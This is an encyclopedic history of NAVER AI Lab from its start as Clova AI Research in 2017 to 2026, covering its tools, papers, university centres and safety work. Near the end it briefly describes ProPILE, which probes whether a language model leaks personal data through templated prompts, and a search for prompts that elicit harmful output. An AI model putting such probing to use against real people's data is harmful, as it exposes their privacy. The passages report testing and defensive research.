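# The history of NAVER AI Lab, from Clova AI Research in 2017 to 2026

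## Clova AI Research inside the assistant business, 2017 to 2020

NAVER AI Lab is the long-term artificial intelligence research group of NAVER, the South Korean internet company that runs the country's biggest search portal. It began in 2017 as Clova AI Research, a team inside the business building a voice assistant, and NAVER made it a separate lab in October 2020. In its first years, the group's official job was to improve a product, but it also published some work with no obvious product use.

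The product was CLOVA, short for "cloud virtual assistant" (early sources write "Clova"). NAVER built it with its subsidiary LINE, whose messaging app was popular in Japan and elsewhere in Asia. LINE (2017) presented the assistant in Barcelona on 1 March 2017 as a platform with two parts. The "interface" used speech and image recognition to take in what the user said or showed to a device. The "brain" used language understanding, translation and a recommendation engine to draw an answer from the two companies' music, news, weather and other services. LINE planned to start with a phone app and a smart speaker, Wave. LINE (2017) reported that a trial version of the speaker sold out quickly that July and that the full version went on sale in Japan on 5 October for 14,000 yen. By June 2019, LINE (2019) listed three more devices, Clova Friends, Friends mini and Desk. The assistant service on CLOVA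 devices ended on 30 March 2023, according to LINE Developers, the company's site for outside programmers.

### Where the group came from and who ran it

Yoon (2017) reported in *Naver, LINE showcase AI platform Clova* that NAVER and LINE were developing CLOVA by improving AMICA, a voice assistant from NAVER Labs, NAVER's technology research arm. NAVER had introduced AMICA in 2016, alongside a web browser and plans for a robot. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported at the time that the company would set up separate research groups in 2017 for fields such as robotics and self-driving.

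The research group's leader, Jung-Woo Ha, also came from NAVER Labs. He joined the Labs in 2015 as a staff research scientist, according to a biography from the trade fair SEMICON Korea. According to a more exact list of posts, which Seoul National University published for a talk by Ha, he was a technical lead there from March 2015 to December 2016 and leader of Clova AI Research from January 2017, two months before the public heard of the assistant. The same list shows that he was product manager of CLOVA's music service from October 2016 to May 2017, so he ran both the research group and a consumer product for about five months.

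Ha is easily confused with Sung Kim, who ran Clova AI as a whole. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, gives Kim's title as founding head of NAVER Clova AI, from 2017 to 2020. Kim was also a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and in 2020 he co-founded the AI company Upstage. Some of the confusion comes from research papers that list Kim as Sunghun Kim, with Clova AI Research as one of his affiliations. Ha's title changed from leader to head of the research group in March 2020, and he held that post until September, just before the separation.

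In an early statement of purpose on its *Research Areas* page, CLOVA AI Research said it was responsible for "advancing the AI technology behind CLOVA". The page gives everyday examples, such as recommending music, summarising news and translating a foreign menu. The statement is undated, but a paper from the group already linked to a page of that name in December 2017.

In *네이버 AI플랫폼 CLOVA 그리고 초대규모 AI HyperCLOVA* ("NAVER's AI platform CLOVA and the hyperscale AI HyperCLOVA"), Ha, Park and colleagues (2021) later described the arrangement as a loop in which data feeds research, research feeds engines and then services, and the users of those services produce new data. They date the loop to early 2017 and report that more than 40% of CLOVA's published research had reached NAVER's services. That figure comes from insiders, covers CLOVA as a whole, and counts "direct or indirect" use, which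 is a generous test.

### Tools the business could use

The paper that linked to the mission page, *NSML* (Sung, Kim and colleagues, 2017), described NAVER Smart Machine Learning, a shared platform for training models. It presented the platform as a way to relieve researchers of time-consuming chores. Most of its authors worked at Clova AI Research, and the others were at HKUST and two NAVER group companies, Search Solution and NAVER WEBTOON. They drew their list of chores from a year of discussion in an online community of more than 25,000 deep learning researchers and developers.

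To train a model on NSML, a researcher typed one command that named a program and a dataset. NSML packed the program into a container, a sealed software environment with its own versions of every library. A scheduler found a server with free graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, and NSML attached the dataset and started the run. It saved copies of the model during the run and posted the score to a leaderboard for that dataset, so that colleagues could compare results and rerun each other's code.

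The prototype ran on 80 GPUs. NAVER researchers who tried it liked it but complained that it sometimes stopped responding for a few minutes. Sung and colleagues also planned to use NSML in the assistant business, automatically copying the best model for each task into A/B tests for NAVER and CLOVA, in which different users get different versions of a service.

A second paper named *NSML* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) followed in October 2018, this time with every author at Clova AI Research. It described a platform for a whole enterprise, on which a team could train a model and then offer it directly to users of a web application. It also addressed a problem raised in the first paper. A large image network of the time might need eight GPUs on one server, and if a cluster's eight idle GPUs were spread over several servers, the job could not start. The new scheduler tried the servers with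 the fewest free GPUs first, which kept the emptier ones open for big jobs. NSML was still in service in 2021, when Ha and colleagues described newer tools on it for comparing training runs.

CRAFT is the clearest case of research that went into a product. It finds text in photographs, the step before reading it, and all five authors listed Clova AI Research at NAVER as their affiliation. Most detectors at the time drew a box around each word, which works badly when the text is curved or very long. *Character Region Awareness for Text Detection* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to produce two maps of the image. One gives the probability that a pixel is the centre of a character, and the other the probability that it is the centre of the gap between two neighbouring characters. Joining the high-scoring areas picks out words of any shape.

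The difficulty was training data, since public datasets of real photographs mark words but rarely individual letters. Baek and colleagues started with synthetic images, where the position of every letter is known, then used the partly trained model to split real words into letters and trained it further on those predictions. They weighted each prediction by how closely the number of letters found matched the word's length, which required no extra labeling. If a word has *l* letters and the model finds *l*ᶜ, the confidence is 1 − |*l* − *l*ᶜ| / *l*, with a floor of zero. Finding six letters in an eight-letter word gives 0.75. When the confidence was below 0.5, they discarded the prediction, divided the word into equal slices and set the confidence to 0.5.

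CRAFT's gains were largest on curved text. On CTW-1500, a test set of curved text, it scored 83.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 75.6 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The margin was much smaller on ICDAR 2015, a standard set of street-scene photographs, where CRAFT scored 86.9 against 85.3.

By 2021 CRAFT was the text detector in NAVER's own document-reading service, which according to Ha and colleagues handled receipts, business cards and identity documents. Research and product work were closely linked here. Bado Lee, the second author of CRAFT, also co-wrote the 2021 article, and the biography printed with it lists only one post at NAVER from January 2018 on, leader of CLOVA OCR (optical character recognition, or reading text in images). Outside that service, *Character Region Attention For Text Spotting* (2020) used CRAFT as the detection stage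 of a system that also recognises the words. CRAFT still appears in *Developing an OCR model for Extracting Information from Invoices with Korean Language* (2026), which criticises how much processing and storage it needs.

### Methods without an obvious product

StarGAN, which edits photographs of faces to change hair colour, apparent age or expression, had a less obvious use in a voice assistant. All six authors listed Clova AI Research as an affiliation, and all but Ha also listed Korea University, HKUST or The College of New Jersey. Most of the work took place during the first author's internship at Clova AI Research.

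StarGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Earlier generators of this kind each translated images from one category to another, such as from black hair to blond. Translating between all pairs of *k* categories in both directions took *k*(*k* − 1) generators, so four categories needed twelve. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) used a single generator for every translation by giving it the target label along with the image.

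Training penalised the generator if its output did not pass as real, if a classifier did not recognise the target label in it, or if the generator could not turn the edited picture back into the original. The third penalty discouraged it from changing anything else. Choi and colleagues also combined datasets with different labels, using a short code that marked which labels the network should ignore. The network could then learn expressions from a small laboratory collection of 4,824 images and apply them to celebrity photographs that had no expression labels.

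Ha and colleagues counted more than 1,800 citations of the StarGAN paper by September 2021. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) points out that StarGAN makes only local changes to a picture and produces only one version for each target label. A successor, StarGAN v2, replaced the labels with style codes to produce varied results.

CutMix is even less tied to any particular service. It alters training images so that a classifier learns more from them, and it works with almost any image network. Five of its six authors were at NAVER's Clova AI Research, one of them jointly with Yonsei University. The sixth was in the part of Clova AI Research that belonged to LINE Plus, a LINE company.

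The problem was that classifiers tend to latch on to the most telling part of an object, such as a dog's head, and neglect the rest. One existing remedy, Cutout, blanks out a random patch so that the network has to use what remains, but the blank pixels teach it nothing. Another, Mixup, blends two whole images like a double exposure. That uses every pixel, at the price of pictures that look like nothing in the world. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a patch out of one training image and filled the hole with the same region of another. They mixed the labels in proportion to the area. For two images *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> with labels *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>, the new image has at each pixel *i* the value

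$$x_{\text{new}}(i) = M(i)\,x_A(i) + (1 - M(i))\,x_B(i)$$

and the label that goes with it is

$$y_{\text{new}} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

Here *M* is a mask with a 1 for every pixel kept from image A and a 0 for every pixel inside the patch, and λ is the share of image A that is kept. Yun and colleagues drew λ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and placed the patch at random. They made the patch's sides √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so its area was 1 − λ of the whole.

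Suppose image A is a dog, image B is a cat, and the patch covers a quarter of the picture. Then λ is 0.75, and each side of the patch is √0.25, or half, the length of the image's side. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch measures 112 by 112. The label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. The usual training loss is then −0.75 log *p*(dog) − 0.25 log *p*(cat), where *p* is the probability the network gives to each animal. This loss is lowest when the network predicts 75% dog and 25% cat. The label depends only on the patch's area, so it is still 0.25 cat even if the patch shows only the carpet behind the cat.

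The main test was ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, with ResNet-50, a standard network of the period. Without CutMix, the network's top prediction was wrong on 23.68% of the 50,000 validation images. With CutMix, the error fell to 21.40%, or about 1,140 fewer images. Cutout reached 22.93% and Mixup 22.58% under the same training schedule. Yun and colleagues reported each method's best score during training, which probably makes all of these error rates slightly too low, including the baseline's. They also pointed out that ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, had an error of 21.69%, but that figure came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is less exact.

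A smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, suggests that much of CutMix's benefit came from mixing the labels rather than just pasting the patches. Full CutMix lowered the error from 16.45% to 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues kept the pasted patches but used only the label of whichever image took up more room, the error fell only to 15.89%.

The benefit carried over to other tasks. The detection score of Faster R-CNN, a system that locates objects in a picture, rose from 75.6 to 76.7 when it started from the CutMix-trained network, and fell to 73.9 when it started from the Mixup-trained one. CutMix had about 700 citations by September 2021, and Ha and colleagues described it as widely used in image recognition research. All the CutMix experiments ran on NSML, which is the work's only visible link to NAVER's infrastructure.

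### An early university tie

NAVER and LINE also funded university research. On 12 April 2018 HKUST (2018) announced the HKUST-NAVER/LINE AI Laboratory, for which the two companies would provide HK$2.46 million over three years. The money would fund fellowships for up to five doctoral students a year, and NAVER and LINE could also offer students paid internships of three to twelve months. The commitment was small, averaging HK$820,000 a year, or HK$164,000 per student if all five places were filled and there were no other expenses.

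HKUST was Sung Kim's university, which may partly explain the choice of partner, though the announcement does not mention him. The possible research topics, which included hand tracking, object detection and an automatic dialogue system, were close to what an assistant might need. The laboratory was to demonstrate prototypes on smartphones.

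## A separate lab for long-term research, 2020 to 2022

On 7 October 2020 NAVER announced that it was moving its long-term AI research group out of CLOVA CIC into a separate institute, NAVER AI Lab. A CIC, or company-in-company, is a NAVER division with much of the independence of a separate firm. Jung-Woo Ha, the head of Clova AI Research, took charge of the lab. Lee reported in *Naver Establishes AI Research Institute* that NAVER also enlarged the group. The company planned to hire many more researchers and expand joint projects with universities, starting with Seoul National University, Yonsei University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST).

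The lab's remit changed along with its name. Clova AI Research had been part of the division whose technology it was supposed to advance, while the new lab was outside that division. Its first subjects were next-generation image and video recognition, large language models and new ways of training AI, none of which was tied to a single product. NAVER still expected to use the results in CLOVA, search and other services, and to share them with NAVER Labs, so the lab had, if anything, more internal customers than before.

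In a June 2021 interview with Asia Economy, *Naver's Ambition for an 'AI Three Kingdoms' with the US and China*, Ha argued for doing such research in-house. He said a company without its own AI research would come to depend on global firms whose models fit Korean language and images less well, and that the company's services would get worse.

The separation was also incomplete. In September 2021 Ha and colleagues still described the lab as the unit responsible for CLOVA's mid- to long-term research, and Ha listed both the lab and CLOVA as his affiliations. NAVER also counted the lab's papers as CLOVA's. In January 2022 it announced 12 "NAVER CLOVA" papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to the affiliations in NAVER's list, ten had at least one author from the lab, and eight of those ten had none from CLOVA. Three of the ten were linked to the lab only through one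 researcher at KAIST. Of the seven papers NAVER announced for ICASSP, a speech and signal processing conference, only one had an author from the lab. The two groups therefore divided the work under the CLOVA name, with most of the machine learning research at the lab and the speech research at CLOVA.

### The mission statement

NAVER set out the lab's aims on its careers pages. The English *AI Lab* page has the motto "Toward Global Top Industrial AI Research Group". The lab was to do long-term research that contributes to the AI community, strengthen CLOVA's global position in research and development, and help NAVER and the people on its platform grow, including small businesses and creators. Its research fields are machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, speech recognition, multimodal learning (which combines, for example, text and images), and user modelling and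 recommendation. NAVER's other English version of the page has the same aims and fields but no motto.

NAVER described the lab differently on its Korean careers site, calling it "the mid&long-term AI research team of NAVER" and saying it aims for research that will surprise the world and contribute to the global AI research community. This description doesn't mention CLOVA or the growth of the platform. Its list of topics is much longer and includes new network designs, training algorithms, trustworthy AI, human-computer interaction and medical image analysis for dentistry.

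These pages are undated. The stored copies are from 11 March 2026 (English, with the motto), 8 May 2026 (Korean site) and 8 June 2026 (English, without the motto), but the wording is probably several years older. The English text lists CLOVA as a beneficiary, which suggests that NAVER wrote it before 2023, when the lab and CLOVA became part of NAVER Cloud. The Korean site lists two university centres that NAVER agreed in May 2021 to set up, so its text dates from then or later.

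Only the Korean site's wording closely fits a turn to fundamental research. On the English pages, one aim is about research for the wider field and two are about NAVER's business, and the motto includes the word "industrial". The difference may be partly due to audience, since NAVER was using the Korean page to recruit research interns, for whom publications matter a great deal.

### Centres shared with universities

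On 10 May 2021 NAVER and Seoul National University agreed to set up the SNU-NAVER Hyperscale AI Center, "hyperscale" being NAVER's word for very large models. Kang reported in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Massive AI Joint Research* that about 100 researchers from the two sides would take part, with several tens of billions of won in funding over three years. The partners wanted to improve a large Korean language model and eventually build a system that understood language, images and speech together. The *Projects* page of AIIS, the university's AI institute, gives a more specific goal of building a Korean system at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within three years. NAVER unveiled its own very large Korean model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021, so it had arguably met much of this goal before the centre started work.

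The agreement with KAIST followed on 24 May. It covered "creative AI", tools that would let anyone with a good story produce high-quality multimedia content. According to Buaeri, in *Naver and KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center*, Ha would run the centre jointly with Jaegul Choo, a KAIST professor and co-author of StarGAN. Buaeri put the investment at hundreds of billions of won, but Lee, in *Naver Opens AI Research Center at Second Headquarters '1784'*, put it at several tens of billions. The lower figure is more likely. The English headline of Kang's article also gives "hundreds of billions", but its text gives tens of billions, so the higher figure looks like a translation error.

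Both agreements involved sharing people as well as money. NAVER researchers became adjunct professors and supervised graduate students alongside regular faculty, while students went to NAVER as interns or on placements. NAVER also shared its supercomputer and data with the Seoul centre. In December 2021 the company opened a research space at Seoul National University. By then, Kang reported in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Large-Scale AI Research*, more than 50 students had worked on joint projects and ten had joined NAVER as interns. The first two adjunct professors there were Sangdoo Yun and YoungJoon Yoo, who had both worked on CutMix. NAVER's ICLR list places Yun at the lab and Yoo at CLOVA, so the universities were dealing with both the lab and CLOVA.

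The KAIST centre opened in April 2022 inside 1784, NAVER's second headquarters. NAVER chose the site partly so that the researchers could see technology in use and talk easily to the company's service departments. About ten professors took part, and three NAVER researchers taught at KAIST as adjuncts. The centre had already produced a method for generating longer videos, which was published at ICLR 2022.

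In a memorandum announced on 30 June 2021, NAVER and the University of Tübingen in Germany planned to research reliable AI, including how to reduce bias in machine learning and how to help users understand how an AI system reaches its results. Ha, fellow lab scientist Seong Joon Oh and the head of CLOVA attended the signing. The partners intended to exchange visiting students and to open a joint institute within the Tübingen AI Center by the first half of 2022. The institute was still being planned in December 2021.

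### HyperCLOVA

Work on HyperCLOVA began in September 2020, a month before NAVER announced the lab. Kang Min Yoo, one of its researchers, recalled how the work started in NAVER's *Technology that opens a new world* (2024). Yoo, who had joined NAVER that July, belonged to the lab but also worked for a chatbot team to bring the research closer to services.

GPT-3 was a poor fit for Korean, which made up less than 0.02% of its training text by character count. For *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a corpus of 561.8 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. The corpus was 97% Korean. Nearly half of it came from blogs, and most of the rest from online communities, news, comments and NAVER's question-and-answer site. They presented the work at EMNLP 2021, a language processing conference.

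They compared eight models, with 137 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 6.9 billion, 13 billion, 39 billion and 82 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The biggest took 13.4 days to process 150 billion tokens on 1,024 GPUs. (NAVER also reported a model of about 204 billion parameters, but it was not part of these tests.)

In the main tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples, and the models received no further training. Larger models generally did better. With 70 examples, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive rose from 73.1% for the smallest model to 88.2% for the largest. But the 82-billion-parameter model scored below the conventional baseline in every comparison, including this one, where the baseline reached 89.7%. It was especially weak at translating from Korean to English, scoring 10.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap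 with a reference translation, against 40.3 for a dedicated system. Kim and colleagues suspected that the corpus contained too little English. They also described the gains from size as monotonic, which slightly overstates them, since the score on a test of sentence similarity fell from 59.5 to 52.2 between the smallest and third-smallest models.

The results improved a lot with p-tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small extra network to produce part of the prompt as numbers rather than words. With p-tuning, the 39-billion-parameter model reached 93.0% on the film reviews, compared with 91.1% for RoBERTa, a smaller model trained specifically for the task. With only 4,000 labelled reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 90.7%, while a multilingual model trained on the same number reached 78.0%.

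One test came from NAVER's smart speakers. If a user asks for a song by the singer IU and then asks "How old?", the system has to rewrite the question as "How old is IU?" P-tuning raised the 39-billion-parameter model's BLEU score on this task from 47.7 to 73.8 when the prompt contained no examples.

Kim and colleagues also found that how they split Korean text affected the model's performance. Korean attaches particles and endings to words, and the method used for GPT-3 can break a Korean character into three meaningless bytes. They therefore split the text into morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, before applying that method. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this raised the score for sorting news headlines by topic from 48.3 to 58.7 but made translation into English slightly worse.

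The last part of the paper covers products, including HyperCLOVA Studio, an interface that let staff with no programming skills build prototypes by writing prompts. In one small trial, nine experts compared titles for shopping promotions. They preferred HyperCLOVA's title about as often as the human-written one, in 33.3% of cases against 31.1%, and called the rest a tie.

CLOVA did most of the work on HyperCLOVA. Of the 37 authors, 33 listed CLOVA as an affiliation, and 23 of those listed no other. Five listed the lab: Sang-Woo Lee, Kang Min Yoo, Minsuk Chang, Jisu Jeong and Ha. Chang listed only the lab, while the other four also listed CLOVA. The three remaining authors worked in NAVER's search organisation or at its subsidiary Search Solutions. The lab's part was not trivial, since Lee was one of three joint first authors, but HyperCLOVA is better described as a CLOVA project with help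 from the lab than as the lab's own model.

### Learning from a contaminated data stream

The lab's role was much clearer in a paper on continual learning at CVPR 2022, the main computer vision conference. All six authors listed the lab as an affiliation, and three of them also listed CLOVA. In continual learning, a model learns from a changing stream of data and tends to forget what it learned earlier. A common remedy is to store a small set of old examples and train on them again.

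*Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) made the problem harder in two ways. The task boundaries were blurry because the same categories could appear at every stage, in different proportions. The data stream was contaminated because some labels were wrong, as often happens when a company crowdsources labels. Keeping varied images in memory is useful, but mislabelled images look unusual and so tend to get in. Choosing only images that fit their labels keeps the errors out but fills the memory with near-duplicates.

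Their method, PuriDivER, gives every image in the memory a score. Each time a new image arrives, the one with the highest score has to go. The score is

$$S = (1-\alpha)\,\ell + \alpha\,c$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model's prediction disagrees with the label, and *c* is the image's average similarity to the other stored images with the same label. The weight α is 0.5 when the average loss of the incoming batch is 1 or less, and 0.5 divided by that average otherwise. When the average loss rises above 1, α shrinks and correct labels count for more than variety.

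Suppose one image has a loss of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9, and another has a loss of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4. With α at 0.5, they score 0.55 and 0.45, so the first is dropped as redundant. If the average loss of the batch is 2, α falls to 0.25 and the scores become 0.375 and 0.475, so the second is dropped because its label looks suspicious.

Some wrong labels still get through, so the next step is to sort the memory into three groups for training:

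- Images with a low loss count as clean, and the model trains on their labels as usual.
- If the loss is high but the model is confident in its own prediction, the new label is a blend of the prediction and the old label.
- If the loss is high and the model is unsure, it ignores the label. Training only pushes it to give the same prediction for a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of the image.

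The method sorts the images by fitting two bell curves to the losses, then two more to the model's uncertainty about the high-loss images. It repeats the sorting in every round of training, so an image can change groups as the model improves.

Bang and colleagues compared PuriDivER with twelve baselines: three ways of filling the memory, each used alone and with each of three existing methods for handling wrong labels. The strongest way of filling the memory, Rainbow Memory, was earlier work by Bang, Ha and others. In the CIFAR tests below, they replaced a set share of the labels at random. WebVision and Food-101N contain real errors, in an estimated 20% of labels. The figures are percent accuracy at the end of the stream.

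| Test | PuriDivER | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 59.2 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 35.6 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 33.4 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 28.8 | 14.8 |
| WebVision | 25.8 | 23.1 |
| Food-101N | 13.4 | 12.0 |

The advantage was large when about half the labels were wrong and small on the real datasets. It nearly vanished (47.1 against 46.9) on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, with one category mistaken for a particular other.

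Choosing the memory well accounted for much of the gain on CIFAR-10. With 60% wrong labels, the scoring rule alone reached 46.9, and the three-way sorting added the rest. On CIFAR-100 the sorting mattered more, lifting the result from 18.6 to 28.8. A fixed α sometimes did better than the automatic rule. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a value of 0.5 gave 37.0, against 35.6 for the automatic rule. The automatic rule's practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the error rate in advance. Bang and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up never introduced new categories as training went on and that the method needed larger tests.

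The experiments ran on NSML and the training used CutMix, so the lab was still using tools from its CLOVA years. NAVER's conference announcement listed Bang under CLOVA only, and Koh and a third author, Seulki Park, as interns at the lab.

### The 40% figure

In NAVER's review of the year's research, published on 27 December 2021, Ha said that "40% of our research results" were behind the AI technologies in NAVER's products and services. In August, NAVER (2021) had already put the share at over 40% for papers accepted that year. Company officials in the December review also credited student internships with about 40% of the year's papers, which is a separate statistic.

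This figure, like the similar one that Ha and colleagues gave in September, covers CLOVA as well as the lab, so it is weak evidence about the lab. One of the August examples was speaker recognition for CLOVA Note, an app that transcribes meetings, and such work is close to a product. If a high share of CLOVA's speech papers were put to use, the lab's own share could have been well below 40%.

Research can also end up in a product without a product team having ordered it. NAVER's August examples included AdamP, an optimiser (a procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training). AdamP removes a part of each adjustment that does nothing to reduce the error. Ha and colleagues presented it as a prime example of long-term research, in a basic field where few Koreans worked. Yet within months of its publication at ICLR 2021, NAVER was using it in X-eye 2.0, a filter for pornographic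 images.

Still, by August, NAVER was already using over 40% of the new techniques in papers accepted since January, which suggests that many of them were closely tied to a service from the start or had a user waiting. NAVER also kept presenting product use as a reason to value the research. The lab seems to have had considerable freedom to choose what it studied, but was still under some pressure to show that the results were useful. When NAVER announced the continual-learning paper in June 2022, it said the work should improve services with unreliable labels but did not name one that was using it.

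## From NAVER Cloud to the Future AI Center, 2023 to 2026

On 4 January 2023 NAVER announced that it would move CLOVA into NAVER Cloud, its cloud computing subsidiary, later that year. The translation service Papago, the browser Whale and the subsidiary Works Mobile would also move there. NAVER (2023) expected closer cooperation between these groups to improve its research and services. Jung-Woo Ha, still head of NAVER AI Lab, said the merger would also help the company's AI expand abroad.

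NAVER's careers pages differ on whether the lab moved too. According to the page for NAVER Cloud's AI teams, both CLOVA and the lab joined the subsidiary in 2023. The index of the same site, NAVER's *Teams*, mentions only CLOVA as joining and lists the lab separately. The lab probably moved. In a paper from May 2023, Ha and two colleagues gave both the lab and NAVER Cloud as affiliations, and by December Ha was executive director of NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Ha had listed both the lab and CLOVA before the merger. Either way, the lab kept its name and its own list of publications.

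### Safety research in 2023

In May 2023, Lee, Park and colleagues published a paper on SQuARe, a Korean dataset for teaching chatbots to handle sensitive questions from people who mean no harm. The questions were contentious (which religion everyone should believe in), ethical (whether to give up a seat to an elderly passenger) or predictive (whether to invest in Samsung). A careless answer could reinforce a prejudice, encourage bad behaviour or cost someone money. The researchers wanted harmless answers that still engaged with the question. For Samsung, an acceptable answer was that future share prices are hard to know, so investors should be careful.

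HyperCLOVA wrote the questions and answers, and people judged them. Lee and colleagues began with 18,566 titles from popular news stories, daily lists of major issues and petitions to the South Korean president's office. For each title, the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA listed related keywords and wrote several questions, imitating ten examples drawn at random from a pool of 50. A filter removed factual questions, and three crowd workers voted on whether each remaining question was sensitive. HyperCLOVA then wrote acceptable and unacceptable answers, which three workers also judged. Lee and colleagues ran this process in three rounds, using the labels from each round to improve the filter and the examples for the next.

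They didn't want to spend the workers' time on easy cases. From the second round on, they therefore picked the answers that most confused a classifier trained to recognise acceptable ones. Their measure of confusion for an answer *x*<sub>i</sub> was

$$\sigma_i = \max_{y}\ \mathrm{SD}_{e}\left[p_e(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here *p*<sub>e</sub>(*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the classifier gives to label *y* after training pass *e*, and SD is the standard deviation over all passes. If the probability of "acceptable" only moves between 0.90 and 0.94, σ is 0.02. If it is 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 over four passes, σ is 0.3, and the answer is worth showing to people.

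The dataset has 49,313 sensitive questions, 42,629 acceptable answers and 46,028 unacceptable ones. The 258 workers often disagreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for whether a question was sensitive and 0.30 for whether an answer was acceptable. For example, the three workers who judged an answer favouring active government spending in a downturn were split between "acceptable", "non-acceptable" and "cannot decide". Some of this disagreement comes from deliberately choosing hard cases, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable is also blurry.

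The trained classifier agreed with the majority label for 74.6% of the test answers. Even so, it was useful as a filter. Lee and colleagues had a language model write eight answers to each question and kept the one the classifier rated most acceptable. In human evaluations, this cut the share of unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3. They described the filtered HyperCLOVA as on a par with the state of the art, but that is true only if GPT-3 goes without the filter. About one in five of HyperCLOVA's answers was still unacceptable. (The GPT-3 version was newer and had extra training to follow instructions and human preferences.)

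Four of the 13 authors listed the lab as an affiliation, including Ha and Hwaran Lee, one of the two joint first authors. Most of the others were at Seoul National University or KAIST. NAVER Cloud funded the project. NAVER (2023) reported in a December review of the year's research that SQuARe had received a best-paper nomination at ACL, a leading language processing conference.

ProPILE, another project from 2023, tests whether a language model leaks personal data. It builds prompt templates from personal details, according to *PIG* (2025), a later paper on privacy attacks. For example, a prompt might give a person's name and address and leave the model to complete the phone number. If the number is right, the model may well have learned it from its training text. People can use ProPILE to check whether a model leaks their own details, and companies can use stronger prompts to test their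 own models.

The survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the ProPILE experiments used OPT-1.3B, an openly available model with 1.3 billion parameters. The HyperCLOVA model used for SQuARe was more than 50 times larger. Larger models can memorise more, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much NAVER's own models would reveal.

NAVER credited ProPILE to NAVER Cloud and its joint research centre with the University of Tübingen, and reported that the paper ranked in the top 10% at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. NAVER AI Lab also lists the paper among its publications, and two of its six authors, Sangdoo Yun and Hwaran Lee, were lab researchers. The joint centre with Seoul National University contributed a third piece of safety work, on using a limited number of queries to find prompts that make a model produce harmful output.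 NAVER's safety research in 2023 therefore came from a network of company teams and universities, and the lab was an important member.

### A centre under the chief executive

On 1 January 2024 NAVER created the Future AI Center, with Ha as its head. The centre reported directly to NAVER's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, Ha oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100. The centre was to research safety technology, develop AI ethics policies and manage the risks of HyperCLOVA X, the language model NAVER had unveiled in August 2023.

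Ha kept his post at NAVER Cloud. His slides for an April 2024 talk, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* ("The great changes brought by hyperscale AI and our response") (Ha, 2024), listed him as head of both the Future AI Center and NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center. On one slide, he set out the dangers of generative AI, including technical faults, deliberate misuse and loss of control, then named a lack of competitiveness in AI as the biggest threat of all. Ha evidently saw building strong Korean models as part of keeping the country safe, so the centre's safety role never implied slowing NAVER's own development.

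NAVER describes the centre as "dedicated to research on AI safety". Its work includes building datasets and benchmarks, provoking language models into producing harmful content to find their weaknesses, defending AI systems against attacks, and aligning models with human values. NAVER also commits to assessing risks and setting up a process for managing safety decisions. Much of this research continues the work of 2023, since SQuARe was a safety dataset and the project with Seoul National University looked for harmful outputs.

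By October 2026 the lab was part of the centre, at NAVER's headquarters rather than at NAVER Cloud. Lee Na-yeon reported this in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (2026) ("What comes after 'homegrown AI'?"), but gave no date or reason for the move. The move most likely happened in January 2024, when NAVER created the centre and put the lab's head in charge of it. NAVER may have wanted to keep long-term research apart from a subsidiary that sells AI to businesses, but both the date and this reason are guesses.

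Ha left NAVER in June 2025, when President Lee Jae-myung appointed him senior secretary for AI policy. Yun, a co-author of CutMix, has been among the lab's most prominent researchers since then. He co-wrote at least eight of the 29 papers on the lab's list for 2025. In July 2026 he was also one of the speakers at ICML, another major machine learning conference, for the NAVER talk *Seoul World Model*, by Kim, Yun and colleagues. His papers and the talk suggest that he holds a senior position, but they don't establish that he succeeded Ha at the lab or the centre.

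The lab continued to work on safety in 2025 and 2026, often as a partner in university projects:

- *Leaky Thoughts* (EMNLP 2025) concerns the exposure of private information by models that reason at length before answering.
- *NegMerge* (ICML 2025) is about machine unlearning, or removing something a model has learned without training it again from scratch.
- *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* (NeurIPS 2025) aims to make image generators safer without further training.
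- *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (CVPR 2026) deals with repeated unlearning in models that handle both images and text.

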